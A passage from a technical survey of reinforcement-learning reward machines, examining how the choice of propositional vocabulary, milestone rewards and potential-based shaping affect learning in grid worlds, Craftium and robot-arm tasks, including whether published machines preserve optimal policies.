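| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Rewarding progress along the path helped every network except the one without memory. E3B gave RetNet and GatedDeltaNet most of the same benefit but reduced the memoryless network's success rate to zero. This fits the researchers' view that exploration helps only an agent that can remember what it finds.

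They conclude that the content of the reward matters more than its frequency, because rewarding returns to known squares made the reward frequent but the results worse. But the two frequent rewards also differed in size. A step of progress earned 0.1, and a return to a known square earned 0.1/128, or about 0.0008. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the reward's content from the effect of its size.

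### What the agent sees besides the labels

The agents in the cookie domain and MysteryPath see only part of their environment. If an agent instead observes the full environment state s and has a machine that gives the correct reward, the reward is Markovian over the pairs (s, u), as in the office world. The best policy π(a|s, u) is therefore as good as any policy that uses the full history.

For this agent, any machine that gives the correct reward is decision-sufficient. Coarse labels can deprive it of the correct reward and of the memory of past events on which that reward depends, but they don't change what it can see. In DoorKey, an agent that sees the whole grid needs only the proposition `at_goal` to act optimally, because the key and the door are in view. Under Malegaonkar and colleagues' definition, DoorKey's goal reward is structurally dense for this agent, although it arrives at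 most once per episode. The current state gives the best prediction of the next one, so every machine that reproduces the returns is perfect.

When an agent's policy or planner takes only labels as input, the vocabulary determines what the agent can know about its environment and also what its reward can depend on. With the DoorKey vocabulary of `has_key`, `is_door_in_env_open` and `at_goal`, all three propositions are false at the start of an episode, wherever the agent stands and whichever way it faces. But the agent needs to know its position and direction to decide whether to turn or move forward. A larger machine cannot recover this information, because every label in the trace is empty until the agent picks up the key.

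### A ladder of state abstractions

For an agent that reads only labels, choosing a vocabulary means choosing a state abstraction, a rule for treating several environment states as one. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) define five kinds in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* and summarise them in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The definitions use Q(s, a), the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Q* is this value when that policy is optimal, and Q-learning is a standard method for estimating Q* from experience.

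| What the abstraction preserves | States may share a group only if they have | Planning over the groups | Q-learning over the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model | the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group, for every action | optimal | optimal |
| values under all policies | the same Q for every action, under every policy | optimal | optimal |
| optimal values | the same Q* for every action | optimal | optimal |
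| the best action and its value | a shared best action with the same Q* | optimal | values may not settle, but the resulting policy is optimal |
| the best action | a shared best action | can fail | can fail |

Each condition is weaker than the one above it, so it allows larger groups. In DoorKey with one key and one door, the key's colour doesn't affect any reward or transition, so even an abstraction that preserves the model can omit it. Suppose the agent can also kick the door, which never opens it and gives a reward of −1 if the door is wooden and −5 if it is steel. The material affects the value of kicking, so an abstraction that preserves the optimal values of all actions must include it. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value can omit the material, because kicking is never the best action. An agent facing the goal should move forward whether it is two or three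 squares away. With discounting, the value of moving forward differs between these two states, so only an abstraction that preserves just the best action can merge them.

If the agent chooses single moves and turns, the three DoorKey propositions meet none of the conditions in the table, because they merge states where the agent should turn left with states where it should turn right.

Dean and Givan, in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm for the strictest condition. It starts from any partition of the states and finds the coarsest refinement in which, for every action, states in the same group have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups. In DoorKey, a designer could start with two groups, "at the goal" and "elsewhere". The algorithm splits "elsewhere" because only some of its states are one move from the goal. It then separates the states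 from which one action leads into the new group, and continues in this way back through the open door to the key. The final groups distinguish positions, directions and the conditions of the key and the door wherever these affect the route to the goal, but never the key's colour.

*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives an example in which the loosest condition fails. The environment has two variables, X and Y, and two actions, here called A and B. When X = 0, A earns 0 and leads to a state in which either action earns 3. B earns 1 and leads to a state in which A earns 0 and B earns 1. These two states both have X = 1 and differ only in Y, and the episode ends after the second action.

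The optimal policy takes A and then B, for a total reward of 3, and the agent can follow it without observing Y. But suppose a learning algorithm treats the two states with X = 1 as one state with value v. It then values A at 0 + v and B at 1 + v, so it chooses B first and collects 2. The vocabulary is too coarse for this algorithm to find the optimal policy, even though it can express that policy. The abstraction preserves the best action, since B is optimal in both merged states, but B is worth 3 in one of them and 1 in the other.

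### Symbols for planning with skills

Much of the detail that the ladder requires for DoorKey is needed because the agent's actions are small. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, consider a robot that must fetch a key and open a lock. It has skills for approaching the key, approaching the lock, picking up the key when close to it, and opening the lock when next to it and holding the key. Four propositions are then enough for planning: the robot is near the key, it is next to the lock, it holds the key, and the lock is open. The same four work for a small grid, a large grid and a physical robot, because the skills handle the differences between them.

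In their account, a propositional symbol names a set of low-level states and comes with a test of whether the current state is in that set. The planner only has to determine whether the agent can carry out a given sequence of skills with certainty. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, states that symbols that can represent the preconditions and effects of the agent's actions are necessary and sufficient for this.

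Applied to DoorKey, this criterion gives different vocabularies for different skills:

| Skills | Propositions needed |
|---|---|
| go to the key, pick it up, go to the door, open it, walk to the goal | near the key, has the key, near the door, door open, at the goal |
| fetch the key, go and open the door, walk to the goal | has the key, door open, at the goal |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues' language model wrote exactly the vocabulary for the three larger skills, plus a redundant `not_has_key`. An agent can plan with this vocabulary if it chooses between those skills, but not if it chooses individual moves.

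"Necessary" here means necessary for judging every possible plan. If the agent also had a skill for switching on a lamp that worked only in the dark, the vocabulary would need a proposition for darkness, even for a task in which the lamp was useless. This requirement suits the setting of Konidaris and colleagues, where the goals change but the environment doesn't, but it keeps propositions that a single task doesn't need.

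It can also keep too little to predict how long a plan will take, even when it keeps enough to show that the plan will work. If one key is nearby and another is far away, the three propositions don't distinguish between fetching one and fetching the other. For plans with uncertain outcomes or differing rewards, Konidaris and colleagues replace sets of states with probability distributions over states, so the planner can estimate a plan's expected reward and chance of success.

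### Relevant to the task, or only mentioned in it

A common piece of advice is to include whatever is relevant to the task. Jong and Stone give "relevant" a precise meaning. Divide the state variables into a set X to keep and a set Y that might be removed. Y is policy irrelevant at a state s if one action is optimal in every state that agrees with s on X:

there is an action a such that Q*(s′, a) ≥ Q*(s′, a′) for every action a′ and every state s′ that agrees with s on X.

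If this holds at every state, an agent can ignore Y and still behave optimally. This is the loosest of the conditions, so the same warning about learning applies.

Variables cannot always be tested one at a time. If a designer duplicates a relevant variable, each copy is irrelevant while the other remains, but removing both loses the information. In DoorKey, `has_key` and `not_has_key` are such a pair.

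Being mentioned in a task description is a poor substitute for relevance, though it is much easier to check. Someone might describe DoorKey as "pick up the key, unlock the door and get to the green goal square". The colour green is irrelevant if there is only one goal, and the description omits the agent's position, which determines nearly every move. In the cookie domain, "eat as many cookies as possible" omits the button, which is needed to produce cookies.

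Relevance can also change during a task. Jong and Stone tested their method on a simulated taxi that must collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Their tests correctly showed that the destination, which any description of the task would mention, affects the best action only once the passenger is in the taxi. A policy for the first stage can therefore omit the destination, but a vocabulary that the agent uses throughout the task must include it.

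A designer who knows how the actions work can get closer to relevance by reasoning backwards from the reward. In DoorKey, the reward depends on reaching the goal, reaching the goal depends on the door and the agent's position, and opening the door depends on the key. This chain includes the position and excludes the colours, and the designer can trace it without knowing any optimal values. It may include too much, because a fact that influences some action need not influence the best one. Dearden and Boutilier, in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, also build their abstractions automatically from a structured description of the planning problem, and accept approximately optimal solutions in return for speed.

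### Using the criteria before the task is solved

Three of the five conditions on the ladder refer to optimal values or actions, which are unknown until the agent has solved the task. Preserving the model does not require these but requires the transition probabilities, which are often unknown too. The search for perfect reward machines needs only recorded experience and propositions that someone has already supplied.

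Jong and Stone learn which state variables are irrelevant in one task and use that knowledge in similar tasks. For the taxi task, which has 500 states, they ran Q-learning 25 times for about 75,000 steps each. They then applied the resulting rules to larger grids with new obstacles, where agents learned much faster with the rules than without them. One rule was wrong even on the original map. It ignored the taxi's row whenever the taxi was in the rightmost column with a passenger, but the row matters if the passenger is going to the upper right corner. To guard against such errors, they made each abstraction an optional high-level action, which the agent could learn to avoid wherever the abstraction did harm.

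Walsh and colleagues also transfer abstractions between tasks, keeping every variable relevant in at least one solved task. They admit that discovering the abstractions takes a very long time, which is worthwhile only if enough similar tasks follow. If the solved tasks are few or the new one is unusual, the variables they keep may not be enough.

Estimated values create a further difficulty because two estimates are almost never exactly equal. In one run of Q-learning on Jong and Stone's two-variable example, the estimates for two equally good actions were 3.00 and 2.60, which made the irrelevant variable look relevant. Jong and Stone deal with this by comparing many runs with a statistical test. Merging states that are only similar requires choosing a tolerance instead.

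Suppose a designer merges states s and s′ if their optimal values differ by at most ε for every action. Let a be the best action in s and b the best action in s′. Then

Q*(s′, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) − ε ≥ Q*(s, b) − ε ≥ Q*(s′, b) − 2ε,

so an agent that takes a in s′ loses at most 2ε by that choice. If it makes such a mistake at every step, its total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2, which is more than the whole reward available in DoorKey. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the tolerance would have to be 0.0005. Actual losses may be far smaller, but the calculation shows that a tolerance that looks strict can guarantee very little over a long task.

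Similarity, like the compatibility of steps in the kitchen and garage example, is not transitive. If s is within ε of s′ and s′ is within ε of s″, then s and s″ can be up to 2ε apart. So here too there may be no single coarsest vocabulary.

Even with exact values and a sufficient vocabulary, the agent may not learn to act well. In another version of MysteryPath, Malegaonkar and colleagues penalized the agent by 1/128 for each step off the path. An agent that knows the path never incurs this penalty, so the best possible return and the information needed to achieve it stay the same. Without an exploration bonus, however, every network's success rate fell to 0.00. The agents learned to stay on known safe squares and never reached the goal.

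Their MemoryS13 environment shows a different failure. The agent must look at an object near the start, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at the end. For a simplified version, the researchers prove that every machine that reproduces the expected returns must remember which object the agent saw, so the reward does depend on this memory. With a narrow field of view and no bonus, GRU, LSTM and RetNet agents still succeeded on only 49% to 50% of attempts, no better than guessing. With the E3B bonus, they succeeded on 92%, 98% and 91%, respectively.

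The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could identify the object from the memory of the unsuccessful GRU and LSTM networks, using two training runs of each. It scored 0.93 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Untrained networks scored at least 0.94 on the same test, so retaining the object required no training in this task. The GRU and LSTM agents had failed to learn to choose the matching object.

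## Intermediate propositions and sparse rewards

Rewarded milestones for the key and the door let a DoorKey agent learn its route in parts, instead of having to complete the whole task by chance before it earns any reward. The time saved depends largely on where the milestones are placed, which is easiest to see in a corridor.

### A corridor in stretches

Suppose an agent starts at the closed end of a corridor with the goal n cells away. Until it has received a reward, it moves left or right with equal probability, except at the closed end, where it can only move right. Let h(i) be the expected number of steps from cell i to the goal. Then h(n) = 0, h(0) = 1 + h(1), and for every cell in between,

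h(i) = 1 + ½h(i − 1) + ½h(i + 1).

The solution is h(i) = n² − i², so the agent needs n² steps on average from the start. For a corridor of 60 cells, that is 3,600 steps.

Milestones can divide the corridor into k equal stretches. We assume that a single reward teaches the agent to walk straight to a milestone, and that from then on it explores only beyond that milestone, as if the corridor were closed behind it. Each stretch takes (n/k)² steps to explore, so all k stretches take k · (n/k)² = n²/k steps. With five stretches of 12 cells, the total is 5 × 144 = 720 steps.

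These assumptions are generous, because real agents need many rewards to learn a stretch and the total leaves out walking along stretches the agent already knows. (One walk to each of the four milestones would add 120 steps.) But the calculation also understates the benefit by not limiting episode length. If episodes end after 400 steps, a random walk reaches cell 60 in about 0.5% of episodes and cell 12 in about 96%.

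When the stretches are unequal, the exploration time is the sum of their squared lengths, so the longest stretch dominates. Milestones at cells 3, 6, 9 and 12 leave a final stretch of 48 cells, for a total of 4 × 9 + 48² = 2,340 steps. A single milestone halfway along gives 1,800 steps. Adding propositions therefore helps little unless they split the hardest part of the task.

The saving is far larger when mistakes undo progress. Suppose one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. An agent that chooses at random needs about 2.1 million steps on average to advance 20 cells. If there is a milestone every five cells and the agent resumes from the last one it has learned to reach, the exploration takes 248 steps on average.

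### How reward spreads back from the goal

Milestones also help an agent that already has a model of its environment. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, analyse value iteration, a planning method that sets every state's value to zero and then repeatedly recomputes all the values from those of neighbouring states. Each round carries information about a reward one step further back. In their example, a small maze with the goal eight steps from the start, the planner needs eight rounds to find a successful policy. Rewards at two states along the way reduce this to three, the longest distance between one reward and the next. In the corridor, the number would fall from 60 to 12. This gain of a factor of k applies only to planning, since value iteration updates every state in each round and doesn't have to find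 the goal by exploring.

The theorems cover deterministic environments in which the agent can reach each rewarded state at most once per episode. Zhai and colleagues show why the second restriction matters with a small Pacman game, where the agent has to eat all the food before a ghost catches it. Winning earned 10 and losing −10 in every version. These are the win rates of a Q-learning agent, averaged over 1,000 trials:

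| Additional reward | After 500 episodes | After 1,000 episodes | After 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 for each piece of food | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 for each piece of food | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 for each piece of food and 1 for each step survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

The agent can eat each piece of food only once, but it can earn the survival reward repeatedly. With that reward, it concentrated on dodging the ghost and neglected the food. A reward machine can reward any event only once by moving to a state in which the event earns nothing.

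The survival reward was also the most frequent one in the table, so frequency is a poor measure of how helpful a reward will be. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*. They built an environment with 101 transitions, three of which led to the goal and earned a reward, and then disabled up to four of the unrewarded transitions. This raised the proportion of rewarded transitions, but an agent exploring at random reached the goal less often.

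They propose looking at bottlenecks instead. A bottleneck is a smallest set of transitions such that every route from the start to the goal uses at least one of them. Their main test is a cooperative grid world in which agents block laser beams of their own colour so that others can pass. On a map with two lasers, the researchers rewarded each agent the first time it crossed each beam, and the agents learned a good policy much faster than without this reward. Delaying the reward by one to four steps progressively weakened the effect, over 30 training runs per setting, even though the number of rewards stayed the same. A proposition that becomes true a few steps after the subgoal, such as "in the next room" instead of "through the door", may therefore be less useful as a milestone.

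Molinghen and Lenaerts tested two algorithms that try to discover useful subgoals by themselves on a harder map with four agents and three lasers. Neither did better than a standard algorithm when crossing a beam earned no reward, but both completed the task when it was rewarded. A designer who names the right milestone can supply information that these algorithms fail to find.

### Training with ARM-FM's machines

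Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained agents with the reward machines that their language model generated, on tasks where the environment itself gives a reward only at the end. MiniGrid is the family of grid worlds that includes DoorKey. In Craftium, a three-dimensional world similar to Minecraft, the agent has to collect wood, stone and iron before it can mine a diamond. Meta-World simulates a robot arm, and they used five of its tasks, such as placing a puck on a shelf. DQN, PPO and SAC are standard learning algorithms.

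| Environment | Algorithm and training length | Compared with | Result with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | DQN, up to 10 million steps | DQN alone, DQN with a curiosity bonus, and a language model choosing the actions | highest reward at every DoorKey size, and the only method to solve three longer tasks |
| Craftium | PPO, 10 million steps | PPO alone | agents completed the whole sequence, while PPO alone made almost no progress |
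| Meta-World | SAC, 15 million steps | SAC with the environment's reward | higher success rates on most tasks |

Each result averages only three training runs. This is convincing on the longer MiniGrid tasks, where the alternatives learned nothing, but it is weak evidence on Meta-World, where the differences varied from task to task. Careful tuning considerably raised the success rate on the shelf task, and an exploration bonus improved most of the others.

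In UnlockToUnlock, the task with two keys and two doors, the agent first learned to collect the machine's rewards for keys and doors. Its success rate on the task rose sharply only after it could do this reliably. The corridor calculation assumes the same pattern, in which the agent learns later stretches after earlier ones.

The agents with a machine had another advantage, because their policies received a description of the current machine state. A separate experiment trained one agent on up to ten grid tasks at once and tested the rewards and the descriptions individually and together. The descriptions alone helped little, the rewards alone helped more, and the agent did best with both. So the milestone rewards probably account for much, but not all, of the improvement.

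These experiments compare agents with a reward machine to agents without one, and none varies the number of milestones. They therefore cannot show whether DoorKey needs both the key and the door as milestones, or whether a tenth milestone would help as much as a second. The closest case to such a test is KeyCorridor, where a person judged the first machine too sparse and asked the model for more intermediate rewards.

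### Can milestone rewards change the best policy?

Creus Castanyer and colleagues claim that their machines preserve the optimal policy of the original task if two conditions hold. No cycle of machine states may have a positive total reward, and the final reward must exceed the total reward of any path that stops before the end. In their proof sketch, they argue that the agent then gains nothing by repeating a cycle and always does best by finishing.

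The argument shows at most that the agent will finish. It doesn't show that the agent will finish in the best way. Suppose the goal earns 1, the discount factor is 0.99, as in these experiments, and two routes lead to the goal. One takes 10 steps. The other takes 14 and passes a milestone at step 7, which earns 0.2. Discounting a reward at step t by 0.99ᵗ gives these returns:

| Route | Goal reward only | Goal and milestone rewards |
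|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, no milestone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 14 steps, milestone at step 7 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

Both conditions hold, because the machine has no cycles and its final reward of 1 is larger than 0.2. Even so, the best route has changed. The training procedure adds the environment's own reward to the machine's, which doubles the goal reward to 2, but the shorter route still has the lower return (1.81, against 1.92 for the longer one). It would be best again only if the goal reward exceeded 5.2, which is 26 times the milestone reward.

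The problem can also occur without discounting. Suppose one route skips the milestone and reaches the goal with probability 0.95, while another always passes the milestone but reaches the goal with probability 0.90. With the goal reward alone, the safer route has the higher expected return, 0.95 compared with 0.90. Adding a milestone reward of 0.2 raises the riskier route's expected return to 1.10, above the safer route's 0.95.

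Zhai and colleagues describe the same problem as a trade-off. In their deterministic setting, an agent rewarded equally for each milestone still takes the shortest path if every route passes the same milestones in the same order. When routes pass different milestones, the agent learns to reach the goal with less computation but may take a longer route. The key and the door in DoorKey are fairly safe to reward because they are milestones on every route. But a version with two keys could lead the agent to take the nearer key when the farther one lies on a faster route to the goal.

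The paper also says that the machines used in its experiments meet the proposition's conditions. The printed machines are short enough to check. The table gives the milestone rewards for one pass through each machine, the reward on the last transition, and the largest total for any cycle:

| Machine | Milestone rewards | Final reward | Largest cycle total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
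| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| UnlockToUnlock | 0.6 | 0.3 or 1.0 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 0.55 | 0.5 | no cycle |
| Craftium | 1.5 | 1.25 | no cycle |
| Meta-World | 1.4 | 1.5 | +0.2 |

(The Craftium listing attaches its rewards for stone, iron and the diamond to transitions that the machine doesn't have. The table assigns them to the transitions that were presumably intended.)

Only DoorKey and BlockedUnlockPickup clearly meet both conditions. UnlockToUnlock and KeyCorridor would also meet them if the environment's own reward of 1 counted as part of the final reward, and Craftium would if its diamond reward were large enough. Meta-World would still not meet them, because the robot can approach an object for 0.2, grasp it for 0.4, let go for −0.4 and start again. Fifteen rounds earn 3.0 before discounting, more than the 2.9 that the machine gives for completing the task once. The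 higher success rates on most tasks suggest that training did not usually end in this loop, but the machine does not prevent it.

Breaking a condition isn't always harmful either. In Craftium, the milestone rewards add up to more than the diamond reward, but the agent still gains by finishing because it needs wood, stone and iron to get the diamond and can collect each reward only once. The risk is subtler in KeyCorridor. Once the agent has the key, the machine accepts opening the red door immediately, but gives an extra 0.25 if the agent first stands in the purple doorway. This gives the agent a reason to make a detour unless the purple doorway is on its way.

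### Potential-based shaping

Milestones can be rewarded without this side effect by using a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each pair of environment state and machine state. At every step, the agent receives an extra reward equal to the new potential multiplied by γ, minus the old potential. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding this reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

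The reason is that the additions cancel. Over an episode of T steps, with the reward at each step discounted in the usual way, they sum to

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the sum depends only on the first state. Every policy's expected return from that state changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

In the two-route example, let the potential be 0.2 after the milestone and 0 before it and at the goal. Reaching the milestone now adds 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 to the reward, each of the next six steps subtracts 0.002, and the last step subtracts 0.2. After discounting, these amounts add up to exactly zero. The agent still receives a reward for reaching the milestone, but the 14-step route is again worth 0.87, less than the 10-step route.

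ARM-FM's proof sketch describes its intermediate rewards as acting like potential-based shaping, because dropping the key cancels the reward for picking it up. However, this cancellation applies only when the agent loses progress. In DoorKey, an agent that holds on to the key and finishes the task keeps the 0.2 reward for picking it up and receives no penalty for the steps in between.

A designer can also compute a potential from the machine alone. Camacho and colleagues treat each transition between machine states as a single action and calculate the value of each state by value iteration. For the corridor with five stretches, a final reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9 per transition, the values before the five transitions are 0.59, 0.66, 0.73, 0.81 and 0.90. The agent then receives a small reward whenever it passes a milestone, and nobody has to choose the amounts by hand. But the potential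 changes only when the machine state does, so an agent that never reaches a milestone learns nothing from this shaping.

### When finer propositions make reward rarer

Replacing a broad milestone with a narrow one can make rewards sparse. Suppose a robot should move its gripper to a cup, and exploration spreads the gripper's positions evenly through the space around it. The proposition "within 1 cm of the cup" is then true 1,000 times less often than "within 10 cm", because the volume shrinks with the cube of the distance.

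Conjunctions have a similar effect. If exploration satisfies each of three independent conditions on 5% of steps, it satisfies all three on about one step in 8,000. Real conditions are seldom independent, and their correlation can make the conjunction more or less likely. A robot is more likely to open a drawer when its gripper is near the handle, whereas a laser crossing requires one agent to hold still in the beam while another moves. The effect is mild in GeoGrid, where two of the 64 cells contain a red object and one contains a red triangle, so an agent visiting cells at random satisfies "red and triangle" half as often as "red".

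Refining the vocabulary does not by itself make reward rarer. A machine over the finer vocabulary can still reward the broad event, since "a red object" is the same as "the red circle or the red triangle". Reward becomes rarer only when the designer makes the machine require the narrow event instead of the broad one. Keeping both often helps. For example, a machine that rewards the gripper for coming within 10 cm, then 5 cm, then 1 cm splits one long stretch without reward into three shorter ones. Rewarding the gripper only for coming within 1 cm would instead make reward rarer than rewarding it for coming within 10 cm.

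*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of milestones too rare to help. In its DrawerWorld environment, a robot arm can open two drawers and lift three boxes. The vocabulary has propositions for whether each drawer is open, whether the robot is lifting each box and whether each box is in each drawer. It has none for the gripper approaching a box, and random movements almost never lift a box. Agents with shaping based only on the machine state scored 0 on all three tasks, as did agents with no shaping.

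### Measuring progress between milestones

One remedy for sparse rewards would be to add a proposition for each stage of the agent's approach to a milestone. Another is to keep the existing milestones and measure how close the agent is to the next one.

*Numeric Reward Machines*, by Levina, Pappas and colleagues, uses distance for this purpose. Its numeric machine gives a reward of −d after each step, where d is the distance to the current target. A second version, called numeric–Boolean, gives a fixed reward r whenever the distance falls and a larger reward R on arrival. This version adds a proposition, "the distance decreased", but a program can generate it for any target without adding a subgoal.

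The fixed reward creates its own temptation. Suppose there are two acceptable targets in opposite corners, so that every move brings the agent closer to one of them. Pacing back and forth forever earns r/(1 − γ), and the agent should prefer to arrive only if

r < R(1 − γ).

With a single target, the agent earns r only on the step back, not on the step away, so the condition relaxes to r < R(1 − γ²)/γ. For R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the earlier limit on r is 0.10 and the relaxed limit is about 0.21. With γ = 0.99, they fall to 0.01 and about 0.02, so a discount factor closer to 1 requires much smaller progress rewards.

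Levina and colleagues tested both versions on a 41 × 41 grid without obstacles. The agent had to visit one, two or three types of object in a fixed order, and each type appeared once or twice on the map. Both versions learned faster than ordinary reward machines with automatic shaping, and their advantage grew with the number of objects to visit. The numeric–Boolean agents, with r = 0.1 and R = 1,000, found the shortest paths.

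The numeric agents found them only when there was a single object to visit. For sequences of two and three objects, the researchers had to raise the final reward from 0 to 10,000 and 100,000, and they leave the reason for later work. A likely explanation is that reaching one target exposes the agent to penalties for its distance from the next. Suppose the agent stands beside the first target, the second is 20 cells beyond it, and γ = 0.9. Finishing the task incurs about 101 in discounted penalties, while stepping back and forth beside the first target forever incurs about 15. A potential equal to minus the total remaining distance would avoid this, because it wouldn't jump when the target changed.

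Distances are easy to calculate on an empty grid, but not for a robot that has to open a drawer before it can reach a box. Li and colleagues instead learn a measure of progress from recorded behaviour. They train one function for each proposition and another for its negation, so a vocabulary of n propositions needs only 2n functions. Each function estimates the discounted value of making its proposition or negation true from the current state. The estimate is near 1 when the agent can do so almost immediately and near 0 when it is far from doing so.

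The method combines these estimates according to the condition on each transition in a machine. For "A or B" it takes the larger estimate, and for "A and B" the smaller. It then multiplies the result by the sum of the transition's reward and the discounted value of the next machine state. The largest product across the transitions serves as a potential, so in principle even a poor estimate leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

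These are the returns after training, averaged over five runs. In the task of lifting the red box, the agent earns reward for as long as it holds the box up, so the numbers are much larger:

| Task | No shaping | Machine state only | Machine state and progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: three triangles in order | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 0.23 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
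| DrawerWorld: lift the red box | 0 | 0 | 1,538 |
| DrawerWorld: find and lift the green box | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |

In GeoGrid, where agents often come across objects by chance, the milestones alone provide almost all the benefit. In DrawerWorld, agents learn only with the progress estimates. These estimates depend on 350 recordings in which the researchers steered the robot by hand to open drawers and pick up boxes, so the rare events still have to be found, but during data collection instead of training. The recordings didn't need to show the complete task. None involved more than one box, and the agents still learned to pick up all three in order.

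The rule for "and" always gives an estimate at least as high as the true value. Suppose a GeoGrid agent stands between the red circle and the blue triangle, with the red triangle 12 cells away. It is one step from something red and one step from a triangle, so the combined estimate for "red and triangle" is as high as if the red triangle were next to it. Factorisation matters here even though the distinctions are the same. With a single proposition for the red triangle, the agent could learn its progress towards that triangle directly instead of combining two estimates. Each proposition would have less data, however, because a random agent visits one particular triangle less often than it visits triangles in general.

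Parac, Ardon and colleagues use a vision-language model instead of training a progress function for each proposition. They show the model the frames of an episode in shuffled order and ask it how far each frame has progressed towards a proposition. They combine the answers by the same rules and use the result as a potential. On GeoGrid, they compared four reward signals, with five training runs each: the reward machine's own reward, shaping from the machine state, shaping from the machine state and the model's progress estimates, and the same shaping with true progress in place of the estimates.

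Shaping based on the machine state sped up learning compared with the machine's own reward. Adding the model's estimates could speed up early learning further, but when the task was to visit three triangles in order, errors in the estimates reduced the final success rate. The estimates did not bring the same benefit on the two tasks with ordering or safety constraints. Parac, Ardon and colleagues attribute this to the rule for "and", which sometimes rewards the agent for apparent progress towards a combination that is still far away. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, but a misleading potential can still keep an agent from finding that policy in the available training time.

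In their main experiments, which trained agents on recorded episodes, the estimates had little overall effect on final success. Across 12 tasks in three environments, they raised the average success rate on one, left it the same on four and lowered it on seven. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The largest fall was from 0.73 to 0.65, on a task in which a robot arm had to put a cube in a drawer and open a window. The success rate for visiting three triangles in order reached 1.00 with and without the estimates, but the researchers reported each run's best checkpoint, which could hide a decline later in training.

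## What a finer vocabulary costs

Automaton size, which warnings against fine vocabularies often mention, can mean the number of labels the automaton can read or the number of states it has. Since p propositions give 2^p possible labels, each new proposition doubles the number of labels, but it adds states only if the task uses it.

### More labels, same states

Suppose a designer adds "the light is on" to the DoorKey vocabulary, but the reward doesn't depend on the light. The smallest machine over the old vocabulary still gives the right rewards if its transitions ignore the new proposition, and no machine with fewer states can do the same. If one could, the designer could run it with the light recorded as off at every step and still get the right rewards. That would make it a machine over the old vocabulary with fewer states than the smallest one, which is impossible.

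This argument assumes that the light can be off at every step, whatever else happens. A proposition that depends on the others can even make the machine smaller. Parac and Ardon built a version of GeoGrid that draws visited objects in yellow. A labelling function could detect from the current image whether the agent has visited all six objects, so a two-state machine could reward a complete tour.

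Each added proposition doubles the number of possible labels, which matters if a program stores the machine as a table with one entry for each state and label. Four states and 20 propositions give about 4.2 million entries. Labeling each transition with a condition, such as "the agent has the key", avoids this because each condition includes only the relevant propositions.

### States come from the task

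A task with k subgoals in a fixed order needs k + 1 machine states, one for each number of subgoals completed so far. If the agent may complete them in any order, the machine needs 2^k states, one for each set of completed subgoals. No two of these sets can share a state, because at least one subgoal is in one set but not in the other. If the agent then completes every subgoal except that one, it finishes the task only if it started from the set that contains it.

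These are the numbers for four tasks in GeoGrid, including the final state:

| Task | Machine states |
|---|---|
| visit one red object, then one blue, then one green | 4 |
| visit all six objects in a fixed order | 7 |
| visit all six, with red before blue and blue before green | 10 |
| visit all six in any order | 64 |

For the third task, the machine needs four states for the red objects (neither, the circle, the triangle, both) and three more for each of the other colours. It needs another if a visit out of turn ends the task in failure. All four tasks can use the same five propositions for colours and shapes, so the vocabulary limits which distinctions a task can use but doesn't determine the size of the machine.

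This kind of growth can be hard to see in a temporal-logic formula. A formula with m subformulas compiles to a nondeterministic automaton with up to 2^m states, one for each set of subformulas. The deterministic automaton may need a state for each set of those states, so the worst case is doubly exponential, with up to 2^(2^m) states.

A short formula shows that the growth can really be this fast. Let "last" be true only at the final step, and consider

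◇(¬last ∧ (p₁ ↔ ◇(last ∧ p₁)) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ↔ ◇(last ∧ pₙ))).

A temporal-logic formula can require that some earlier step had exactly the same label as the final one. Each new proposition adds one clause to this formula. But a deterministic automaton for it needs a separate state for every set of labels that may have occurred so far, because the next step could be the last, and its label could be in one set and not in another. If every label is possible, the automaton needs at least 256 states for three propositions, 65,536 for four and more than four billion for five.

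Adding a clause also changes the task, since two steps must then agree on one more fact to count as a repetition. Here too, the states multiply because the task uses the new distinction. The same formula is much less of a problem in GeoGrid, where the five propositions produce only seven labels, so there are at most 2^7 = 128 sets to track.

### When the machine has to be learned

For a designer who writes the machine by hand, unused labels cost almost nothing. A learning algorithm has to find out that they are unused. With n states and p propositions, it must choose one of n next states for each of the n · 2^p combinations of state and label, so there are

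n^(n · 2^p)

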